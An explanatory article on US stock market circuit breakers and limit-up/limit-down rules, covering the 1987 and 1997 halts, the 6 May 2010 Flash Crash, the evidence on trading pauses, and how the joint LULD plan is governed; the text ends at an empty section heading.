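# Circuit breakers and limit-up/limit-down rules in US stock markets after the 2010 Flash Crash

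## How US stocks trade and what a trading pause is for

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far, too fast. US stocks have two kinds. The market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in all US stocks and stock options when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls by a set percentage from its previous close. Limit-up/limit-down (LULD) applies to individual stocks. It keeps trades in a stock inside a moving price band and, if trading stays stuck at the edge of the band, imposes a trading pause of at least five minutes on all exchanges at once. The market-wide rule dates from 1988 and was a response to the crash of October 1987. LULD came after the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

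The term "circuit breaker" comes from electrical engineering. *Circuit breakers* (Moser, 1990) explains that a breaker is a preset switch that shuts off activity beyond what a system can carry. Someone must choose the cut-off level in advance, and people temporarily can't use the system when the switch trips. The designer accepts that loss because wrecking the system would be worse. Much of the argument over trading halts is about whether the market was close to breaking down when trading stopped.

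### Orders, venues and the Chicago futures

A bid is a commitment to buy a certain number of shares at a stated price, and an offer is a commitment to sell. An exchange keeps each stock's unfilled bids and offers in a list called the order book. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody meets that price. A market order sets no price. If the best bid is $39.98 for 300 shares and the best offer is $40.00 for 200, a market order to sell 300 shares gets $39.98. A market order to sell 5,000 uses up that bid and then fills at lower and lower bids until every share is sold, which takes a fraction of a second on a modern exchange. If the book holds few bids, the last shares may sell at an absurdly low price. IFLR's *PRIMER* traces the wild prices of 2010 to this practice of immediately matching every order with whatever is in the book.

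Stop orders make a fast fall in price worse. A stop order stays inactive until the price reaches a level the investor chose earlier, and then typically becomes a market order. Investors use stop orders to limit their losses. In a fast fall, one batch of stop orders pushes the price down to the level that triggers the next.

Most standing bids and offers come from market makers, firms that quote both a bid and an offer for a stock and earn the gap between them. A market maker loses money when the price moves against it or when it trades with someone who knows more, so in a panic it widens the gap or cancels its quotes. Many market makers today are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs send and cancel orders within fractions of a second. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) recently processed more than a trillion messages in one day for the third time in its history, according to *U.S.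 Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (Basar, 2026).

US stocks trade on many exchanges, each with its own order book. WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) counts 17 exchanges, up from about eight in 2005, and three more with approval to start. Brokers and other firms also match orders privately, off the exchanges. In June 2026, Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, said that trading had increasingly moved off the exchanges over two decades (Markets Media, *SEC Moves Towards Tokenized Field of Dreams*, 2026).

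The securities information processor (SIP) merges and publishes the quotes and trades from all the venues where stocks trade, so that everyone can see the best bid and the best offer on any of them. The primary listing exchange, usually the NYSE or Nasdaq, is where the company chose to list its shares, and it runs the auctions that open and reopen the stock. Katten's *The SEC Is Through With the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) explains the trade-through rule as a ban on buying above the lowest displayed offer or selling below the highest displayed bid. In June 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the rule. The trading firm Citadel Securities has objected, and Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* (2026) notes that the proposal gave no date for a final vote.

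Connault (2020), writing for the exchange IEX, describes how a market-wide halt works. The index provider computes the S&P 500 every second. When the index crosses the threshold, the SIP notifies the exchanges. Each primary listing exchange stops trading in the stocks it lists and sends the SIP a message for each one. The SIP passes these messages to the remaining venues, which then stop trading too. During the halt, the listing exchange still accepts and cancels orders but doesn't match them, so the book can fill with bids that are higher than offers. On 9 March 2020, just before trading resumed in QQQ, a fund that trades like a stock, the best bid on Nasdaq was $205 and the best offer was $187. About 25,000 shares on each side overlapped around $193. A reopening auction resolves the overlap by matching the collected orders at one price.

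US stock prices are also affected by trading in stock index futures, which are contracts whose value follows an index. A fund can use them to cut its exposure to 500 companies with one sale instead of 500. The main one, the E-mini, trades electronically at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and is regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) rather than the SEC. Arbitrageurs link the two markets. When the future is cheaper than the stocks in the index, they buy the future and sell the stocks, so selling that starts in the futures market spreads to the stock market.

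### From the 1987 crash to the halts of 27 October 1997

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 508 points, or almost 23%. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, put much of the blame on "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling mechanically as prices fall, regardless of price. That day three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold the equivalent of $2.8 billion in futures. They had all assumed that there would be buyers. The Task Force called this an illusion of liquidity (the ease of selling without moving the price).

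The next day, trading stopped in many individual stocks, several options and futures exchanges closed partway through the day without coordinating with anyone, and rumors spread that clearinghouses (the bodies that settle trades) had failed. The Task Force's best argument came from these events. It argued that a market under that much pressure will stop anyway, through jammed phones and clogged computers, so regulators should plan the halt in advance rather than wait for "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". It also held that stocks, options and index futures were one market. It wanted a single agency to coordinate the rules across them, and thought the Federal Reserve was well qualified to do it.

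The exchanges in New York and Chicago wrote matching rules. The SEC approved the rules for stocks and the CFTC approved those for futures, with no single agency in charge of both. From October 1988, trading would stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400.

Those triggers were set in points, which turned out to be a mistake because the Dow rose. A 250-point drop was a 12% fall in 1988 but only 4.5% by July 1996. The exchanges halved the length of the halts and later raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, which were still much smaller percentage falls than the original triggers had been.

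The rule halted trading on only one day before 2020, October 27, 1997. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) reports that, with Asian markets in turmoil, the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%, at 2:36 p.m. It had fallen at least that much in percentage terms on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading stopped for half an hour, and most firms had their traders wait. The NYSE published price indications for only a few stocks because few had a sizeable imbalance between buyers and sellers. After trading resumed at 3:06, more than 82% of the S&P 500 stocks on the NYSE were open within four minutes.

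S&P 500 stocks then fell much faster, losing 0.10% a minute, compared with 0.01% in the morning and 0.03% leading up to the first halt. At 3:30 the Dow's loss reached the 550-point trigger, and the market closed half an hour early. Prices fell again the next morning, then rallied, and the Dow finished up 337 points.

Nearly all the firms that SEC staff interviewed thought the second trigger had pulled prices toward it, because traders knew that hitting it would end the session (the "magnet effect"). The staff concluded only that it "may have" done so, which seems right because they had just one afternoon of trading to study. Some sellers certainly did not take the halts into account. Firms running quantitative trading programs told the staff that their models did not include the chance of a halt, and that they could not have added it that afternoon.

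The firms disagreed among themselves about whether halts were worth having at all. Many traders disliked them on principle, but officials in risk management and retail business mostly wanted to keep them, with higher thresholds. In April 1998 the exchanges moved to percentage thresholds of 10, 20 and 30, which the regulators lowered after 2010.

### The case for stopping trade, and the case against

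*Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) gives the standard explanation of why stopping a market can help it. Investors who think prices have fallen too far are free to buy, but they don't know what price they will get.

An investor who believes a stock is worth $40 may see it trading at $36 during a rout. If he sends a market order, it might fill at $36, at $33, or, if the price has rebounded by the time the order reaches the exchange, at $41. A limit order at $36 caps the price he pays, but he has to submit it before he can see what everyone else is doing, and it is most likely to fill when the stock is on its way to $30. Neither order lets him act on all the information he would want. Greenwald and Stein call this uncertainty transactional risk. In their models, it rises sharply when a very large wave of orders arrives, so bargain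 hunters hold back just when their buying is needed, and the price ends up far from where it would settle if everyone could see everyone else's orders.

A halt gives those buyers time to gather. Orders collect, the exchange publishes the imbalance, and buyers can see roughly where the stock will reopen before committing. *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, by Lucy Ackert for the Government Office for Science, quotes Greenwald and Stein as saying that the purpose of any circuit breaker is to "stimulate value-buyer responsiveness".

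Investors who have borrowed to buy stock must put up more cash when prices fall, and brokers sell their stock if they don't. Subrahmanyam points out in *Stock market circuit breakers* that a halt gives these investors time to find the cash, which prevents some forced selling.

A pause helps only if there are buyers to wait for. If the companies really are worth less than yesterday, a halt only postpones the fall, and meanwhile it prevents trades that both sides want to make. Subrahmanyam cites the economist Eugene Fama's objection that volatility does no harm when it comes from rational changes of mind about value, and that nobody has a good test for when it is "excessive".

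A pause also keeps people from getting out of their positions when they may need the money. The SEC warned in 1998 testimony that investors who could not trade because of an early close might begin to lose confidence in the markets. One firm lost an estimated $1 million or more on 27 October 1997 because the market closed before it could get out of an options position. Traders told SEC staff that on a day when many options expired, such losses could have been severe across many firms. When only one market stops, Moser points out, hedgers can't use a gain in the closed market to cover a loss in the open one, and orders that can't trade in the closed market move to the other. These problems are more a reason to pause New York and Chicago together than a reason to avoid pauses.

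Evidence from before 2010 gives little support for trading pauses. Subrahmanyam found no consistent evidence in the research that halts or price limits calm prices. He describes a well-known study by Lee, Ready and Seguin that compared halts in individual NYSE stocks with "pseudo-halts", equally large price moves in the same stocks when trading continued. Volume was higher for three days after the real halts than after the pseudo-halts, and volatility was higher for one day. The halts may not have caused these differences, because exchange officials often stop a stock because they know news is coming, and big news would probably have made trading volatile either way.

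In *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, Goldstein and Kavajecz (2000) studied how NYSE traders behaved around the two halts in 1997. According to Subrahmanyam's summary, the order book was thin the next day because traders were reluctant to resubmit orders that had expired. Buyers had already withdrawn between the halts, the opposite of what Greenwald and Stein's argument would suggest. But 1997 isn't a fair test of that argument, because the first halt interrupted a market that was still working, and traders then faced the threat of an early close.

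### Halts, price bands and delays

People use "circuit breaker" loosely, for devices that do quite different things.

A halt temporarily stops all trading, at any price. A fall in prices may trigger one automatically, or exchange officials may halt a single stock because the company is about to publish news. The trading pause under the limit-up/limit-down (LULD) rules is a halt in one stock.

A price band allows trades only within a set price range. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* (2012) explains that a band prevents trades at bad prices, whereas the single-stock breakers that US exchanges introduced in June 2010 tripped only after such a trade had happened, so a typing error could stop trading in a stock. Trading can still come to a standstill under a band if, for example, the lowest permitted price is $36 and nobody will pay more than $34. Futures exchanges, which have used daily price limits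 for generations, are familiar with this problem. LULD therefore combines a price band with a trading pause.

A delay slows every order by the same small amount, in calm markets and in panics. IEX uses a coil of fiber-optic cable to hold up incoming orders by 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond. That is long enough for the exchange to update its prices before a faster trader can take advantage of an old one. It is too short to give people time to think, and it does not stop a fall lasting several minutes.

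## The crash of 6 May 2010 and the five-second futures pause

In May 2010 no rule could halt trading in an individual falling stock on every US exchange at once. The market-wide circuit breaker required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow, which was down about 9% at its lowest point on 6 May. The remaining safeguards belonged to individual exchanges. CME had an automatic pause for its futures, and the NYSE had a mechanism that slowed trading in the stocks it listed. Both took effect within a few minutes of each other, with very different results.

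CFTC and SEC staff spent almost five months reconstructing the afternoon's events. They published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days after the crash and a final report on 30 September. The CFTC lists both under the heading *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### From the sell order to the pause

Worry about Greek debt had pushed prices down all day, and buyers of futures had been withdrawing. Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the investigation, said in the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that bids in the full E-mini order book fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon. The bids closest to the current price held steady, so anyone watching only those would have missed the decline. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME, said that for most of the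 critical hour the gap between the best bid and the best offer was a single tick, or 0.25 points.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. The regulators did not name the firm, but Reuters identified it later that month as Waddell & Reed. According to the final staff report, the firm used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The firm had made a similar sale within the previous year, using human traders as well as programs that adjusted for price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts that time took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

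Volume was a poor guide to how many buyers there were. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000, the program would sell 3,600, even though no new buyers had arrived.

SEC and CFTC staff found that high-frequency traders bought many of the first futures contracts and soon had bought about 3,300 more than they had sold. They began to sell at 2:41 p.m. Over the next few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of all volume, but cut their holdings by only about 2,000. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded another 27,000 and increased their holdings by about 200. The staff compared this trading to a game of hot potato.

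Meanwhile, real buyers were disappearing. According to Berman's figures, the entire order book held bids for only 15,000 contracts at 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 roughly four minutes later. The E-mini fell more than 5% in under five minutes, and arbitrage spread the decline to stocks in New York.

At 2:45:28 CME's "stop logic" paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to CFTC and SEC staff, this breaker trips when the latest price would trigger a batch of stop orders that would carry the price outside a preset range. For the E-mini the range was six points either way, a little under 0.6% at that afternoon's prices. CME's system stopped matching orders before such a cascade could begin, but traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause.

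Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and then climbed. According to Duffy's figures, the contract rose from a low of 1056 to about 1113 by 3 p.m. The big seller's program was still running during the first part of the rebound and finished at about 2:51.

### Single stocks at a penny and at $100,000

Most shares fell and recovered with the index, and about 86% of securities never traded as much as 10% below their 2:40 price. But for several hundred others, the worst declines came after the futures had begun to recover.

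The SEC interviewed the firms that normally stood ready to buy. Many had pulled out because they had reached their own limits on losses, positions or risk. They also didn't know whether the prices on their screens were real. They couldn't trade on faulty data, and they weren't sure they wanted to trade even if the prices were real. In effect, Berman said, many firms had private trading pauses, which took effect at different times and in different ways. He compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting, so many people can't see the field.

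Procter & Gamble's stock, for example, fell from more than $60 to $39.37 in about three and a half minutes, and was back above $60 roughly a minute later. Berman was baffled that the whole market lacked buyers for $25 million of stock in one of America's biggest companies at a 23% discount. The discount grew by another 13 percentage points before enough buyers appeared.

In less heavily traded stocks, the bids ran out. Market makers had to quote both a bid and an offer, but they could use prices at which they never expected to trade. Many left placeholders called "stub quotes" in the book, such as a bid of one cent or an offer near $100,000. Once the genuine bids were gone, market orders to sell traded against the stub quotes. Bids for the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Some of its shares traded at one cent and others at over $30 within the same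 second. At 2:57:08 somebody bought stock in the auction house Sotheby's for $99,999.9999 a share.

That evening the exchanges, together with FINRA, the body that polices brokers, decided to cancel trades at prices 60% or more away from the last price at or before 2:40. They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, out of 7,878 that had traded. The CFTC and SEC staff broke the cancelled trades down by time:

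| Time of trade | Cancelled trades | Of these, at five cents or less |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2:40 | 209 | 148 |
| 2:40–2:45 | 91 | 6 |
| 2:45–2:50 | 11,446 | 5,158 |
| 2:50–2:55 | 4,703 | 1,928 |
| 2:55–3:00 | 2,011 | 175 |
| After 3:00 | 2,301 | 1 |

Only 91 of these trades took place in the five minutes when the futures were falling fastest. A Vanguard fund that tracks the whole US stock market had fallen with the market and was well into its recovery when it traded at 15 cents at 2:55:32.

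Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) like that one were hit hardest. ETFs, the most common kind of exchange-traded product, hold baskets of assets and trade like stocks. They made up about a tenth of all securities but 227 of the 326 with cancelled trades. A market maker in an ETF normally values the fund using the prices of the stocks it holds, and trades those stocks to offset risk. Both are very hard to do when the stock prices make no sense.

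The exchanges chose the 60% threshold after the event, and it was arbitrary. When only one or a few stocks are involved, they usually cancel trades 10% to 20% away from a fair price. On 6 May, an investor who sold a $40 stock for $15 had the trade cancelled, while one who sold it for $17 did not. In ETFs alone, the exchanges let stand more than 8,000 trades at 20% to 60% below the 2:40 price.

Cancelling trades also penalizes buyers, who are most needed when prices are falling. A firm that bought at $15 and sold at $38 in the rebound could have its purchase cancelled but not its sale, leaving it owing shares it didn't have. Market makers told the staff that uncertainty about which trades would stand made them less willing to buy. Price bands avoid this problem by preventing absurd trades, which is a good argument for using them instead of cancelling trades afterwards.

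### The NYSE slows down alone

The NYSE had a mechanism for slowing a fall in a stock's price. When the price moved too far too quickly, it hit a "liquidity replenishment point", and the exchange paused automatic trading in that stock so that more buyers could arrive.

But the same stocks also traded on other exchanges, which did not have to pause when the NYSE did. The trade-through rule protected only quotes that a trader could reach immediately, so the other exchanges could ignore the NYSE's slow ones. For example, the NYSE might have bids for 5,000 shares at $38, while the other exchanges have bids for 300 at $38 and, below that, only a placeholder at one cent. A market order to sell 2,000 shares would normally fill entirely at $38. If the NYSE were paused, 300 shares would sell at $38 and the other 1,700 might sell for a penny each, even though the NYSE still had enough bids at $38 to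 fill the whole order.

The NYSE cancelled no trades, while Nasdaq cancelled 12,306 and NYSE Arca, a separate electronic exchange under the same owner, cancelled 4,903. This shows only that the trades at absurd prices took place on other exchanges. NYSE-listed stocks, including Accenture, were still affected.

Some people told regulators that the slow-downs had made things worse by driving orders to emptier venues. Others said the slow-downs had gathered buyers who then absorbed some of the selling. By the staff's count, 56 of the 3,277 securities listed on the NYSE (1.7%) had cancelled trades, compared with 42 of the 2,946 listed on Nasdaq (1.4%), which had no such slow-down. The two groups of companies differ, so the small gap means little. Still, if the slow-down had given NYSE stocks much protection, one would expect their rate to be lower than Nasdaq's.

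The NYSE's slow-downs do not look like a main cause of the collapse. Nearly 83% of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on the NYSE. The firms that Berman and his colleagues interviewed said the slow-downs worried them as a sign of extreme volatility but did not stop them from sending orders where they wanted.

In the minutes before 2:40, Nasdaq and another exchange, BATS, also began bypassing NYSE Arca by declaring "self-help" against it. The trade-through rule normally required an exchange to send an order on to any rival showing a better price, but self-help allowed it to bypass a rival that repeatedly took longer than a second to respond. Arca was the primary listing exchange for almost all ETFs and for 225 of the 326 securities with cancelled trades.

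Firms involved in many of the absurd trades generally told the SEC's investigators, who had expected to hear a lot about self-help, that it had caused them no problems because they sent orders directly to each exchange through their own systems. The overlap with Arca's listings probably reflects how badly ETFs fared everywhere, rather than harm from self-help. Even so, the declarations show how the rules worked in a crisis. Each exchange could decide by itself to stop dealing with another, and no one was responsible for deciding whether they should all stop together.

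### The dispute over causes

The final staff report focused on the large sell order and the existing shortage of buyers. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit", but also that the markets "went into shock" when the sell program arrived.

CME Group replied the next day that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and that the seller had traded more than half of them while the market was rising. The seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. These are serious objections, although CME had an interest in defending a customer and its own systems. The data firm Nanex added another in October 2010, after examining the seller's individual trades. It found that the program had posted offers and waited for buyers rather than selling straight into the remaining bids.

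Berman answered that the critics had looked for the wrong kind of effect. CFTC economists had studied how the order changed other traders' behavior and found that its impact took several minutes to spread. On this view, a small share of sales at 2:44 proves little, because traders were still passing along the contracts sold at 2:35. Offers that wait for a buyer also do harm, since a buyer who takes one is no longer available to the next seller.

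In *The Flash Crash*, CFTC economist Andrei Kirilenko and three co-authors sorted the accounts trading the E-mini by behavior and classed just 16 as high-frequency traders. These accounts made up almost a third of the day's volume, but together they rarely held more than about 3,000 contracts in either direction, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. Kirilenko and his colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, but that their response to the selling made prices more volatile.

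Berman reported similar evidence from the stock market, where 17 high-frequency firms made up 40% to 50% of dollar volume on 6 May, about their normal share. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 p.m. they went from roughly neutral to net selling, and afterwards they traded much less. He thought they had joined the decline but had not started it.

In April 2015 US prosecutors named a new suspect in the crash, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They charged him with fraud and "spoofing", or placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. On 6 May his program had kept large sell orders a few steps above the best offer for more than two hours. At times they made up a fifth or more of all the sell orders in the book. This may well have discouraged buyers, but Sarao had turned the program off by about 2:40, just before the steepest part of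 the fall, and he had used similar methods on many days without a crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, neither of which required prosecutors to prove that he had caused the crash. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin used detailed order records to test the government's theory. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash, and found the data consistent with the staff's original explanation of a badly executed sale in a nervous market. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen instead stressed that arbitrage between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund broke down during the fall, so buyers in one market stopped helping to absorb the selling in the other.

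The staff's account has held up fairly well, at least as an explanation of why the market was so fragile and what pushed it down. The firm's earlier sale of the same size lends it some support, because that sale took five hours and did no comparable damage. But it took place on a different day with different buyers, so it can't show whether a slower program would have prevented the crash on 6 May.

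### What one five-second pause can prove

CME credited its pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally that restored equilibrium". The timing fits that claim, since the E-mini had been falling almost without a break before the pause and began to rise after it. The big seller kept selling, so the rise must have come from a change among the buyers or the fast traders, not from a lack of contracts for sale. The pause could plausibly have caused that change, because for five seconds nobody could sell a contract to anyone else and every program had a chance to place new bids.

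Buyers might have returned even without the pause. By 2:45 the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in a few minutes, with no news to justify the drop. Kirilenko and his co-authors found that over the next 23 minutes, traders building longer-term positions were net buyers of more than 110,000 contracts, over 12 times as many as in the same minutes of the previous three days. The pause may have attracted some of them, or they may have bought because the price was low. This kind of breaker trips only after violent price moves, which often reverse, so prices would frequently rebound after a pause even if the pause had no effect.

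Prices can rebound without a pause on every exchange, as those of some individual stocks did that day. Accenture recovered within seconds of trading at a penny, and Procter & Gamble within about a minute. Both had first fallen much further than the E-mini, which might count in favor of pausing. However, the E-mini is one of the most heavily traded contracts in the world and would probably have attracted buyers sooner than Accenture even without a pause. Futures were also already recovering when these stocks rebounded, which gave buyers of stocks some reassurance.

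Studying many pauses would give much better evidence than studying the one on 6 May alone. CME's stop logic had tripped several times in the autumn of 2008, in conditions that CFTC and SEC staff considered similar. Researchers could compare what happened after those pauses with what happened after equally sharp falls that did not quite trigger one.

The claim that the pause restored order in the stock market is much weaker, because almost 99% of the cancelled trades took place after 2:45. The E-mini trades only on CME, so CME could stop all trading in it by stopping its own computers. Neither CME nor the NYSE could do the same for Accenture's shares, which trade on several exchanges. This difference in reach is the main lesson from comparing the two devices, and it holds whether or not the five-second pause caused the rally.

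Five seconds is also too short for a fund manager to notice a bargain, check the news and decide to buy. If the pause worked, it probably did so by giving computer programs and the people supervising them a moment to reset. That is some support for very short pauses in automated markets, but little evidence on whether a halt of five minutes or a whole afternoon would bring in the cautious human buyers Greenwald and Stein had in mind.

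## How competing exchanges were bound to one pause rule

Before 2010 a US exchange could stop trading in a stock it listed, but its rivals could keep trading it. After the crash the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, called in the heads of the exchanges and FINRA, and SEC staff asked them to propose a pause that would apply everywhere. The SEC (2010) approved their proposal on 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, as a six-month trial.

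### The trial that one bad trade could trip

The trial began with the stocks in the S&P 500. If a stock's price moved 10% or more within five minutes, its primary listing exchange had to pause it for five minutes, and every other stock and options market had to stop too. The SEC's investor education office says in *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* (2010) that the listing exchange could extend the pause if buy and sell orders were still far out of balance. After ten minutes, the other exchanges could resume trading even if the listing exchange had not. The rule applied only between 9:45 a.m. and 3:35 p.m., to avoid disrupting the open and the close.

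A trade could trigger a pause even if it was a mistake. The first pause came within about a week, when an error made shares in the Washington Post Company jump instantly from $460 to $919.18, according to Fortune's *Circuit breakers yes but how about the market breakers* (2010). On 29 June someone reported a sale of 8,820 Citigroup shares at $3.3174 while the stock was trading at around $3.80. The sale was worth less than $30,000 and the reported price was wrong, but trading in one of the country's biggest banks stopped everywhere for five minutes.

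In The Trade's *SEC under fire over 'rushed' circuit breaker* (2010), Joe Saluzzi of the broker Themis Trading complained that errors like this happened all day long. Previously, he said, someone would have corrected the price and nobody else would have known. Jamil Nazarali of Knight Capital, a large trading firm, thought the SEC could easily have foreseen the problem if it had spent more time on public comments.

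In September a trading firm entered an order for Progress Energy, a utility, at the wrong price. Fortune's *Progress Energy joins flash crash crowd* (2010) reports that the stock fell from about $44.50 to $4.57 before the pause took effect, and that Nasdaq cancelled about 57 trades. The pause stopped further damage, but it could not prevent the trades that triggered it.

Regulators extended and widened the trial. They added the stocks in the Russell 1000, an index of large companies, and some exchange-traded products in September 2010, then almost all other listed stocks in June 2011. The SEC also approved fixed rules for cancelling trades after a pause, replacing the 60% threshold that exchanges had improvised on 6 May. Exchanges would cancel trades that were beyond the price that triggered the pause by at least 10% for stocks up to $25, 5% for stocks above $25 and up to $50, and 3% for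 more expensive stocks. In November 2010 the SEC approved rules against stub quotes that required market makers to keep their bids and offers within a set distance of the best prices.

Rushing may have been the better choice, even though Nazarali was right about the flaw. The more careful replacement didn't start operating until almost three years after the crash. In the meantime, a false alarm usually stopped trading in only one stock for five minutes.

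### From joint plan to permanent rule

In February 2011 a committee of outside experts advising the SEC and the CFTC recommended adding a limit-up/limit-down process to the pauses. It also recommended making market-wide halts shorter and basing them on a broader index than the Dow.

Thirteen exchanges and FINRA filed a joint limit-up/limit-down plan on 5 April 2011. The SEC received 18 comment letters and extended its deadline for a decision three times, the last two with the exchanges' consent. The exchanges amended the plan on 24 May 2012, and the SEC approved it a week later, on the last day allowed.

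According to the approval order (Federal Register, 2012), erroneous trades set off halts throughout the earlier trial. LULD's price bands should block most such trades, and its pauses depend on standing bids and offers rather than completed trades, so a misreported sale like Citigroup's can't directly pause trading in a stock.

NYSE staff had also simulated the bands using data from 6 May. Accenture's worst five-minute fall that day was 99.98%, compared with 6.43% in the simulation. This was useful evidence that the bands would block absurd prices, but the simulation left out the trading pauses, and old data can't show how traders would have behaved if they had known about the bands.

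The exchanges planned to start in February 2013 but started on 8 April. At first, the plan covered only large stocks and major exchange-traded products, and it did not apply during the first 15 minutes or last half hour of the trading day. It was due to cover all stocks, from open to close, within six months.

The SEC approved LULD as a one-year pilot, but it lasted six years. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) counts six extensions of the pilot and 14 amendments after the launch, including fixes for problems that appeared on 24 August 2015. The order made the plan permanent on 11 April 2019.

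The evidence for making LULD permanent was fairly good, though mixed. SEC economists had found that, depending on the method, LULD reduced extreme and short-lived price swings compared with the 2010 trial. The exchanges found fewer cases of six or more trades in one stock being cancelled on the same day. But another SEC staff study found more pauses and cancelled trades in smaller stocks than under the 2010 trial. The SEC replied that this could be due to faulty reference prices, which a 2016 amendment had since corrected. All these studies compared different periods, so changes in the market may explain some of the differences.

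On the day it approved LULD, the SEC also approved separate rules from 16 exchanges and other self-regulators for a new market-wide circuit breaker. These replaced the Dow with the S&P 500 as the benchmark and lowered the thresholds from 10%, 20% and 30% to 7%, 13% and 20%. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time would end the day's trading. In *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*, Nazareth, Citera and colleagues cite an SEC estimate that the market had fallen far enough to reach the 7% threshold 13 times since 1962.

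These rules were also a pilot, and were still one when trading halted four times in March 2020. The NYSE applied to make its version permanent in July 2021. The SEC held up the application, partly because the NYSE had not committed to taking part in tests of the system or to reviewing its design over time. The NYSE added both commitments, and the SEC approved the rule on 16 March 2022, two days before the pilot expired. The NYSE thought the 2020 halts had calmed the market. In its order (Federal Register, 2022), the SEC found the evidence for this inconclusive, but was satisfied that the halts had worked as designed and had not appeared to do harm.

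### One shared plan and a set of matching rules

LULD is a national market system plan, a joint rulebook that exchanges file with the SEC and must then follow. Its legal basis is Section 11A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1975 to link the separate stock markets. It allows the SEC to "authorize or require" exchanges and FINRA to act jointly on matters for which they share responsibility. They benefit from this authorization because competitors that privately agree on when to stop doing business may violate antitrust law.

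Under the SEC's Rule 608, the exchanges write and sign a plan, and the SEC publishes it for comment. The SEC can approve the plan only if it finds that the plan serves the public interest, the protection of investors and fair and orderly markets, or otherwise furthers the purposes of the Act. Each exchange must then follow the plan and make its members follow it. The members are mostly brokers, some of which run private trading venues. They don't sign the plan, but each exchange and FINRA must adopt a rule that requires its own members to comply.

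The exchanges and FINRA each have one vote on the limit-up/limit-down plan's operating committee. A simple majority can settle technical procedures, but changing the plan normally requires every member's signature and the SEC's approval. If at least two-thirds of the members support a change but some refuse to sign, the committee can ask the SEC to make the change itself, so one exchange can't necessarily stop an amendment.

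Each exchange has a vote, so a company that owns several exchanges has several votes. When LULD became permanent in 2019, the NYSE's owner had five of the 14 votes, Cboe had four, Nasdaq had three, and IEX and FINRA had one each. The NYSE's owner and either Cboe or Nasdaq had enough votes to settle a technical question, and all three companies together had well over two-thirds of the votes.

New exchanges have to join LULD, and the SEC made this a condition when it registered the Texas Stock Exchange in September 2025. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Amendment* (2026) lists the steps. The exchange joined the plans that govern the shared market data, signed a copy of LULD with its own name added, sent copies to the existing members and filed the signed plan with the SEC on 12 June 2026. The amendment took effect on filing because it was purely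 technical, and the exchange expected to open in July. Any registered exchange can join the same way, including 24X, a new exchange designed for trading around the clock. The existing members don't vote on admission, so they can't use the plan to keep out a competitor.

Leaving the plan is much harder than joining it. A member needs the SEC's permission and must give 30 days' notice. Four comment letters in 2011 warned that withdrawals could leave some venues outside the rule. The SEC replied that it expected to let an exchange leave only if the exchange had stopped trading the stocks the plan covers.

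Each exchange has its own version of the market-wide circuit breaker in its rulebook and must file any changes with the SEC. There is no joint plan or operating committee. In practice, one exchange goes first and the others copy it. The NYSE told the SEC that it expected the other stock exchanges and FINRA to file "substantively identical" proposals once its permanent rule was approved. NYSE Chicago did so two weeks after the approval, and its version took effect immediately.

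Separate filings make it easier for the rules to diverge, although the SEC can reject a version that doesn't match. They also cover the options exchanges, which have to stop trading when stocks do.

Neither arrangement binds CME, because the CFTC regulates futures exchanges. CME opposed LULD in 2011, calling it too complicated and poorly coordinated with other safeguards. It pointed out that pausing individual stocks would distort the calculation of an index while its futures were still trading. The SEC called this a serious concern but thought protection for individual stocks was essential, and left the problem for review during the pilot. Stopping stocks and futures together still depends on two regulators and their exchanges choosing compatible rules, as it did in 1988.

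### What a venue must do, and who checks

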